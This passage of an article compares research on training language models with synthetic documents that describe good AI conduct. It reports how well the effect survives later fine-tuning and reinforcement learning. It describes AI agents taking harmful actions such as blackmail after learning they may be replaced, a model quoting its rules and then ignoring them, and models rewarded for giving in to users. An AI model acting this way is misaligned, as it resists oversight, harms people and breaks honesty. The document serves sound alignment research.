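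With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents made the model follow the charter more often. The paper's main text gives the increase as 34 percentage points, but its full table of results gives 20. With reinforcement learning and no private reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. All the models trained that way chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time, whatever documents they had been trained on.

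When the model could reason privately, the documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. In its reasoning, the model often repeated phrases from the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Reinforcement learning didn't always weaken the effect of the synthetic documents. In a Python 4 experiment with private reasoning, it increased the use of practised rules to more than 70% and of unpractised rules to only about 20%.

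### How far to trust the dispatcher

Most of this evidence comes from one invented world, and most of the models had only one training run per condition. The models' general assistant training used about a tenth as much text as Olmo 3's and included no training on human preferences. Baines and colleagues built their documents from published descriptions of the method, and they expect AI companies to have better recipes.

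The charter also differs from most values a developer would want to teach, because nothing in ordinary web text suggests that the crew with the most deferrals should go first. The model had to learn that rule entirely from synthetic documents. Ordinary web text does contain a great deal about apologies, fairness and keeping one's temper. Synthetic documents about conflict could build on this, although they would also have to compete with all the text about people getting even.

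In a more realistic experiment in the same paper, synthetic documents still reduced harmful behavior. The researchers repeated the test in which an AI agent learns that its company may replace it, using the published documents that explain why it should stay calm, but replaced some of the good fine-tuning conversations with bad ones. When 2% of the conversations were bad, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 31% of cases if it had been trained on the documents and 65% if it hadn't.

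The documents therefore still prevented about half of the harm. But the rate with no bad conversations had been 6%, so even a small number of them did a lot of damage. With 20% bad conversations, the model trained on the documents behaved as badly as the original model. Qwen3-32B didn't reach that point until 80% of the conversations were bad.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Documents | Later training | Main tests | Did the effect last? |
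|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs making high-stakes choices | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | Multiple choice | Largely |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | SFT, then reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness | Blackmail and similar scenarios | Yes |
| OpenAI | The same kind as Tice and colleagues' | Reasoning training without safety training | Multiple choice, chat and longer tasks | Mainly on multiple choice |
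| Baines and colleagues | An invented charter | General training, then examples of the task | Choosing crews | Only when later examples didn't contradict it |

These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI found the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, and its version trained on good documents did best on blackmail, the main problem that Anthropic's documents were meant to address. In the Qwen experiment, documents also reduced harmful actions. When two studies used the same or a similar test, their results usually pointed in the same direction. The results differ mainly on how far the effect extends and what can undo it.

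The type of test probably explains most of the difference between the first and third studies. Tice and colleagues' main results came from questions that resembled the documents, and the effect might also have faded on tests less like the documents.

The content of the documents can't explain that difference, because both studies drew on the same collection. It might explain why Anthropic had more success than OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's documents describe Claude by name and set out its values, and later training teaches the model to answer as Claude. OpenAI's model was trained on documents about many different AIs, such as Astra, with nothing to indicate that it was like them. The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic got a large reduction in blackmail with just over 300 million.

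Later safety training is another plausible explanation. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the same good behaviour that its documents described, so each could strengthen the other. Kutasov and colleagues also found that making safety training more varied, by adding more complex instructions and tools the model didn't need, improved the model's behaviour in the blackmail tests and similar scenarios. By contrast, OpenAI's training rewarded only correct answers, and some of the dispatcher's examples rewarded the opposite of what its documents taught.

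Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the study by Tice and colleagues, accepts that its method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through a company's full post-training. It also points out that Anthropic didn't test its documents against reinforcement learning that encourages the opposite behaviour. The group is now running tests of this kind on a 120-billion-parameter model.

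Model size is the weakest explanation for why the effect faded. In the dispatcher experiments, the documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model and their strongest effect on the largest one. If that trend were general, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect than Tice and colleagues did, but it saw a smaller one. O'Brien and colleagues, who could not reliably reproduce their results at other model sizes, suspect that the training settings were responsible. Those settings differ between all of these studies, and any of them could affect the results.

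Researchers could separate the explanations by training copies of one model on each kind of document and giving every copy the same tests. Half of the copies would get reinforcement learning that rewards good conduct, and the other half would get reinforcement learning only on technical problems. For conflict, another group should be rewarded for pleasing the user. Users often prefer an assistant that agrees with them, so this group would show whether a model that has read about standing firm politely still does so after being rewarded for giving in.
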